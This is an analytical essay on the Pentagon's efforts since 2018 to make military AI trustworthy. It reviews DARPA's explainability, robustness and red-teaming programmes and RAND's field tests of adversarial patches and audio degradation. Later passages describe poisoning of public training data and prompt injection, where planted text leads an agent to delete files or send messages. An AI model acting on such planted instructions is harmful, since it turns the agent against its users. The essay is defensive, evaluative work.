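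The topic matches a July 2018 DARPA call for proposals, *The Physics of Artificial Intelligence (PAI)*. DARPA issued it under another fast-funding scheme, Disruptioneering, so Porter may have confused the two schemes. The call required applicants to compare their prototypes quantitatively with current practice, and to report how well the prototypes withstood spoofing and how much data they needed. Porter found this kind of benchmarking missing elsewhere.

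One $1 million award went to engineers at the University at Buffalo, who wanted to help drones avoid collisions by building the physics of how things such as birds fly into their models. *DARPA awards UB engineers $1 million to 'teach' physics to AI systems* (University at Buffalo, 2019) reported that they expected the models to need less data, but the project had only just begun. The approach is easier to apply to flight than to recognising a launcher under a net, since no simple law describes what a hidden launcher looks like.

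### What Explainable AI delivered

Porter's answer to the problem of trust was DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which had begun in 2017 and aimed to make models explainable while keeping their performance high. According to the summary in *XAI* (2022), from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, the goal was to give developers a range of methods to choose from, so that they could trade some performance for clearer explanations where necessary.

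Eleven teams worked on such methods, and about 12,700 people took part in their experiments. Some teams found that training a model to explain itself could improve its performance, although DARPA had expected a trade-off. But none of the methods suited everyone, because a developer and a soldier need different explanations. An attempt to build a computer model of how people understand explanations proved too ambitious.

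The most practical result was the Explainable AI Toolkit, a collection of free software. It can produce a heat map showing which parts of an image affected a model's output, for example by covering each part in turn and recording how far the score falls. If covering the forest clearing lowers the score for "launcher" more than covering the launcher does, the model has probably learned the wrong thing. People still have to work out why the highlighted parts matter. The CDAO included the toolkit in its own testing software, and the company Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue work on this and a related toolkit.

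The programme also showed that trust depends on more than explanations. Turek said that people whose first experiences with an AI system went well tended to trust it too much afterwards, while those who started badly trusted it too little. He suggested planning users' early encounters with a system to teach them how far to trust it. He still thought explainability needed a lot of work, and Porter's complaint that these systems were hard to trust still applied.

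### What the work on spoofing delivered

Two months after Porter testified, DARPA (2019) described a new programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). Its researchers were to develop defences against broad classes of attack, not just particular ones, and a theory of why models are vulnerable.

Much of what they released was for testing defences. DARPA's *GARD* lists four main products:

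- Armory, a platform on which researchers can run known attacks against a defence under repeatable conditions.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that began outside the programme.
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors in the real world.
- A set of "test dummies", which are defences with known faults that researchers can practise on.

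The dummies were necessary because, according to DARPA (2021), researchers often believed a defence would work against many attacks, then found that even minor variations defeated it.

GARD wound down in the 2024 budget year, for which the Pentagon had requested $10 million. Turek said that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the CDAO. This is a modest claim, because even the best available defence may be weak. He did not say that the programme had achieved the guarantee in its name. The tools have outlasted the programme, and JATIC's *Introduction to HEART*, a guide to part of the Pentagon's testing software, describes a selection of methods from the toolbox.

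DARPA started its next programme, SABER, because little was known about attacks outside the laboratory. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said there was no well-developed way to check AI systems already on the battlefield for vulnerabilities. SABER is meant to build a team of friendly attackers who will test autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises over 24 months. In February 2026 the defence company BAE Systems had a $3.9 million contract for the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

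This partly supports Porter, since more than six years after her testimony the Pentagon still could not properly test fielded systems for the weakness she had described. But also according to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. The danger on the battlefield could be smaller than laboratory results suggest, or greater if an enemy combines several methods.

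### Verification and certification

Porter's office was also working with military laboratories and foreign partners on faster ways to verify and certify AI systems. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and certification is the formal approval that follows. Her written statement gives no budget for this work.

A mathematical proof can sometimes cover every case within stated limits, while ordinary tests cover only the cases someone thought to try. The simple launcher classifier described earlier gave one image a score of +1.5. If no pixel changes by more than 0.01, that score can fall by at most 1 (10,000 pixels × a change of 0.01 × a weight of 0.01). The score therefore stays above zero, and no change within that limit can make the classifier miss the launcher.

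Such proofs are much harder for deep networks, but a DARPA programme called Assured Autonomy made some progress. Its researchers built a machine learning system for avoiding other aircraft and tested it in a real aircraft. Turek said the programme had shown that engineers could make "assured statements" about certain classes of algorithm. But a proof holds only under its assumptions, so proving that a system can withstand faint changes to pixels does not show that it can withstand a camouflage net.

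### Who should do what

Porter divided the work among three organisations according to how soon they could expect results. The JAIC would deploy existing tools on a large scale in the near term. The DIU would look for commercial technology likely to become useful in the next 12 to 24 months and test it in small projects. DARPA would work with national laboratories and universities on longer-term problems that companies were likely to neglect.

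She expected them to exchange ideas and results continually. The DIU would show that a product worked in principle, then hand it to the JAIC to "wring it out" and report what was missing. The JAIC would also work out which metrics mattered to military users, so that researchers could aim for them. The E-3 maintenance project went from the DIU to the JAIC in this way.

The plan needed cooperation between Porter's side of the Pentagon and Deasy's, and it had to overcome the department's slowness. Representative Bacon told Porter and Deasy that new technology was often two or three years out of date by the time the Pentagon fielded it. Porter wanted several quick rounds of trial and correction instead of cycles lasting years, but she admitted the problem was "not solved".

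In 2024, after Porter had left office, Turek described much the same division of work, with the CDAO in place of the JAIC. He added that the quickest way to spread DARPA's research through the armed forces was sometimes to let a company turn it into a product first, because the company would then have its own reasons to maintain it.

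## Who disagreed, and what the evidence since then shows

Hardly anyone argued with Porter directly. Her colleagues at the Pentagon accepted her list of weaknesses but wanted to move faster than she did. Researchers later questioned some of her claims without mentioning her, doubting that attacks like the one on the stop sign would work outside the laboratory. Her criticisms may also be out of date now that models are larger and more general.

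### Does rigour cost too much speed?

Dana Deasy argued for speed at the same hearing in December 2018. He had run technology for large companies, including JPMorgan Chase, and he told the House Armed Services Committee that he was most struck by the Pentagon's "clock speed", meaning how quickly an organisation can try something, drop it and move on. Under purchasing rules, he often had to describe a finished system one to three years ahead. He wanted to plan only the next 90 to 120 days, try a product, find its shortcomings and go back for a better one. In written testimony to the committee, he called for a culture "comfortable deriving advantage from risk" and warned that Chinese and Russian investment threatened to erode America's military lead.

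Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran Project Maven for two years before becoming the first director of the JAIC, made a fuller argument to senators in March 2019. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), the printed record of the hearing, he said that the first version of an algorithm was never going to make a major difference. Its purpose was to let operators say that it wasn't good enough and explain what they needed. He thought that people who had never used AI regarded it as science fiction, so the armed forces had to give it to them before anyone could work out how to fight with it.

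This is a better argument than pointing to China. Testers can only measure performance in conditions they have thought of, and Porter's own warning about unfamiliar data implies that a model will encounter conditions they haven't. Early use is one way to discover them.

The Second World War offers some historical support too. Both sides used radio and radar equipment that the enemy soon learned to defeat. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded from this that the advantage goes to whichever side is fastest to notice that its equipment has been defeated, withdraw it and replace it. They estimated that developers could design a fix for an AI system within days or weeks and install it within hours.

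Porter conceded much of this. "AI is all about speed," she told the House committee, and she agreed that the United States could lose its lead. Deasy described his work as a complement to hers. Shanahan called Maven's algorithms brittle and said that his team had never fielded one without a "rigorous and disciplined" testing process. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about emphasis, though that can decide which projects get time and money. Deasy had promised that the JAIC would start requiring rigorous testing methods for AI projects costing over $15 million a year. Three months later, Shanahan told senators that the center's oversight of these projects was not fully in place.

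The other two witnesses at the Senate hearing agreed with Porter. Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, said that AI had no engineering discipline behind it and tended to fail in unexpected ways. Michael Brown, the director of the DIU, wrote in his statement that the DIU's partnership with the JAIC was meant to "institutionalize the rigor Dr. Porter spoke of". Both men worked in the part of the Pentagon that she helped to run, so Shanahan's agreement about brittleness is stronger evidence than theirs.

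The argument for learning from use also has a gap, because operators can only report the mistakes they see. Early fielding will therefore produce many complaints about false alarms but few about missed launchers, the errors that worried Porter most. Counting the misses requires a prepared test in which someone already knows where the launchers are. Zhang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They could estimate how long a repair would take, but thought the time needed to notice an attack would depend partly on luck.

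Such a test can be done in months. In the E-3 aircraft maintenance trial that Porter praised, the DIU first compared the supplier's predictions with records of past maintenance, and the whole trial lasted six months. Brown reported that early results pointed to 28 percent less unscheduled maintenance across six of the aircraft's subsystems, and over 32 percent less across ten subsystems of the C-5 transport. The DIU also held an open competition for programs that find objects in overhead images. It said the best programs were 300 percent more accurate than the government's baseline, and that the winner helped emergency workers find flooded areas and blocked roads after Hurricane Florence.

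Brown was reporting on his own organisation's projects, and the maintenance savings were still only potential. The projects do show that delay keeps aircraft grounded and slows rescues, and that a team can move quickly while still measuring against a baseline, but none of the projects had to contend with an enemy.

The Pentagon has since had more trouble measuring how well AI performs than speeding up its work on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence And War*, a report for the think tank CSIS, Kuntz (2025) agreed with Deasy and Shanahan that the armed forces need AI for deterrence and fighting. But she found that the department lacked tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms would be, and did not appear to be developing them. She thought this put military effectiveness and compliance with the laws of war at risk.

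DARPA's SABER programme, which is building a team to attack the military's own AI systems, could fill part of the gap. But it may come late for some of those systems, because DARPA said in 2025 that the ground vehicles and aircraft it planned to test could be in service within one to three years, and the programme was due to last two.

The Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, which compared AI with human teams, shows the appeal of speed. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reported that, in initial results, machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. The extra options are useful only if they are sound, and a commander who has to check 30 times as many may lose some of the time the machine saved.

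### Do adversarial attacks matter outside the laboratory?

Porter told Congress that people could spoof AI systems "pretty easily". The RAND study is the most serious challenge to that remark, though it does not address her. Zhang and colleagues imagined American forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. AI would sort the data and people would check whatever it flagged. The researchers assumed the enemy could not get into American networks, since an enemy with that access would have more destructive options than altering images. The enemy would therefore have to change the object itself or the signal it sent.

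They first tested how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a simple image classifier that was right 73 percent of the time, then attacked it with the method Goodfellow and colleagues had published. An attacker with an exact copy of the model cut its accuracy to 8 percent. An attacker who knew neither the design nor the training data, and had to build a substitute model to practise on, still cut it to 18 percent. So secrecy was a weak defence for this classifier, at least against someone able to alter every pixel.

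The attacks worked much less well outdoors than in digital tests, where the patches had cut detection rates almost to zero. The researchers drove a Jeep around a remote site with foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They fixed printed patches to the Jeep, or laid them along its route, to confuse three detection models, and assumed the enemy knew everything about those models. The printed patches worked only at low altitude, because above about 100 feet the camera could no longer make out their patterns.

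Military aircraft often watch from many miles away. Zhang and colleagues estimated that at such distances a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field, which rules out hiding a moving vehicle. They added that even a patch that fooled the model in 99 percent of frames would fail once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second, which would be enough to track the vehicle.

The second calculation is less convincing than the first because it assumes, as the researchers acknowledge in a note, that errors in different frames are unrelated. But one frame of video looks much like the next, so a patch that works in one will probably work in many of those that follow. The vehicle might go undetected for a minute and then be detected for a second or two, which would make it harder to track.

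In their radar test, the RAND researchers simulated small metal reflectors on top of vehicles. The reflectors lowered a detection model's score from 57 to 32 out of 100, but it recovered to 56 after the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors. This seems to conflict with *Hacking AI*, in which Andrew Lohn, a member of the RAND team, warned that developers often can't patch a model's weaknesses. Both can be true if retraining protects a model only against attacks the defenders have already seen.

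Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, because cheaper and simpler tricks often work better. They could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected the original researchers had chosen their best examples.

Their results are less reassuring about brittleness. One of the three models often labelled the Jeep a building even without patches, and two of the three had not been designed for desert conditions. The results were worse in the sound tests, where a program for identifying speakers was right 82 percent of the time on recordings in Mandarin. A sophisticated attack reduced its accuracy to 70 percent, but ordinary static reduced it to 56 percent, and lowering the sampling rate (the number of times per second that a recorder measures the sound) reduced it to 32 percent. Cutting the sampling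 rate by just 10 percent seriously reduced accuracy, though listeners could not hear the difference.

The comparison is a little unfair because the sophisticated attack was designed to fool transcription software. Still, if an enemy can do more harm by degrading a recording than by crafting an adversarial one, the system is fragile in a way Porter would have recognised, though she may have been wrong about which kind of deception to fear most.

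RAND's main remedy was to combine several kinds of sensor, since a printed patch that fools a camera won't fool a radar. But Zhang and colleagues warned that combining sensors carelessly can also fail. They examined the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across the road. In the last 5.6 seconds, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded its record of her movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Although nobody was attacking the car, the crash supports Porter's advice to look at the whole system as well as the model.

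Hinton (2023), a British Army officer, reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial AI*, an article for the Alan Turing Institute. He argued that these attacks are very difficult to move from the laboratory to the battlefield, where angles, distances and background noise keep changing. His article is sometimes useful as a summary, but it adds little independent evidence, because his figures for the football field and the 3.3 seconds match RAND's. He still took the danger seriously, complaining that developers put security second to getting their systems to work and reporting that specialised attacks can overcome every known defence. He also cited a test by the security company McAfee in which a small sticker on a 35-mile-an-hour sign led a Tesla to read it as 85. The Tesla was a commercial car, whereas Porter's example used a home-made classifier.

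A defender of Porter's view could also point out that the RAND study did not cover decoys, which make a system detect things that aren't there, or attacks through a computer network, and that it did not test data poisoning. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, an article from West Point's Lieber Institute, proposes that the United States secretly corrupt its adversaries' training data and calls this operationally viable. The article makes a legal and strategic case, so it doesn't prove that the method would work, but it shows that military thinkers take it seriously as a weapon.

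Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also answered the sceptics, arguing that adversarial attacks may be rare in everyday life but that military systems face opponents with the time, energy and ability to construct them. Such an opponent might repeat an experiment hundreds of times until it worked.

Because the Jeep's patches failed at height, they would not fool an aircraft many miles away, but a small drone may fly below 100 feet, and a ground vehicle sees most things from closer than that. SABER is testing autonomous vehicles of both kinds. DARPA points out that laboratory researchers control the data and can see inside the model, which an enemy may not be able to do, and it regards the risk in war as largely unknown. The evidence supports this more cautious position better than Porter's "pretty easily" or RAND's reassurance.

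### Have larger, general models removed the weaknesses?

Porter was describing the systems of 2018, most of which did a single task. The leading models of 2026 learn from huge collections of text and images, and people can direct them in ordinary language. Some work as agents, carrying out a series of steps with software tools. A defender of these models could reasonably say her criticisms apply to an earlier technology. The measurements of image and sound classifiers described above can't settle this, because general models are built and used differently.

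Porter's claim that AI is narrow is now largely out of date. A 2018 classifier could only sort inputs into the categories its developers had chosen. A single general model can now translate a letter, write a program and describe a photograph without retraining for each task.

A model that can attempt almost any task may still do some of them badly, so a buyer would need to test it on the job that soldiers will give it, as Porter advised for narrower systems.

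General models have removed much of the labelling work that Porter complained about. They learn mostly by predicting parts of text and images that nobody has labelled for the purpose, and a user can then describe a new task in a sentence instead of collecting thousands of examples. But public websites contain few classified radar images, so a model's training data may still include very little of what a military analyst works with. The armed forces also need labelled examples to test a model, however it was trained, because they can't calculate how many launchers it misses unless someone has marked the launchers.

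Reliance on public data makes poisoning harder to prevent. Hinton said it would be a huge task to make sure that data from across the internet contain nothing bad. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, described experiments with Wikipedia and LAION, a large public collection of images and captions, in which small changes to a source could enter the training data of language and vision models. It also described the Pravda Network, a Russian-linked operation that places manipulated content on open sites, including some language editions of Wikipedia. A model may learn from this content during training or find it later when it looks something up.

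These cases show that an outsider can get false material into the sources of training data. They don't show how much a particular model's answers would change, or that anyone has corrupted a military system this way. Even so, developers of general models have to worry about tampering across much of the public internet, whereas Porter was thinking of a developer guarding a training set when she warned that people would "try to mess with your data".

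General models can also produce written explanations of their answers, which the classifiers Porter criticised could not. An analyst can ask why a model labelled a vehicle a launcher, then check the image for the launch rail mentioned in the explanation. This is a real improvement, but the analyst still lacks a reliable account of how the model works, because the explanation is itself an output and may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. The explanation could mention the rail when the answer actually depended on the forest clearing.

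Adversarial inputs now include text that an enemy plants in the documents and web pages an AI agent reads while it works. The agent may treat this text as an instruction and act on it, for example by deleting a file or sending a message, whereas a classifier that makes a mistake produces the wrong label. RAND's finding that patches stop working at a distance doesn't apply to planted text, which an agent can read from anywhere. How often such an attack would succeed depends on the model, the tools it can use and which actions need a person's approval.
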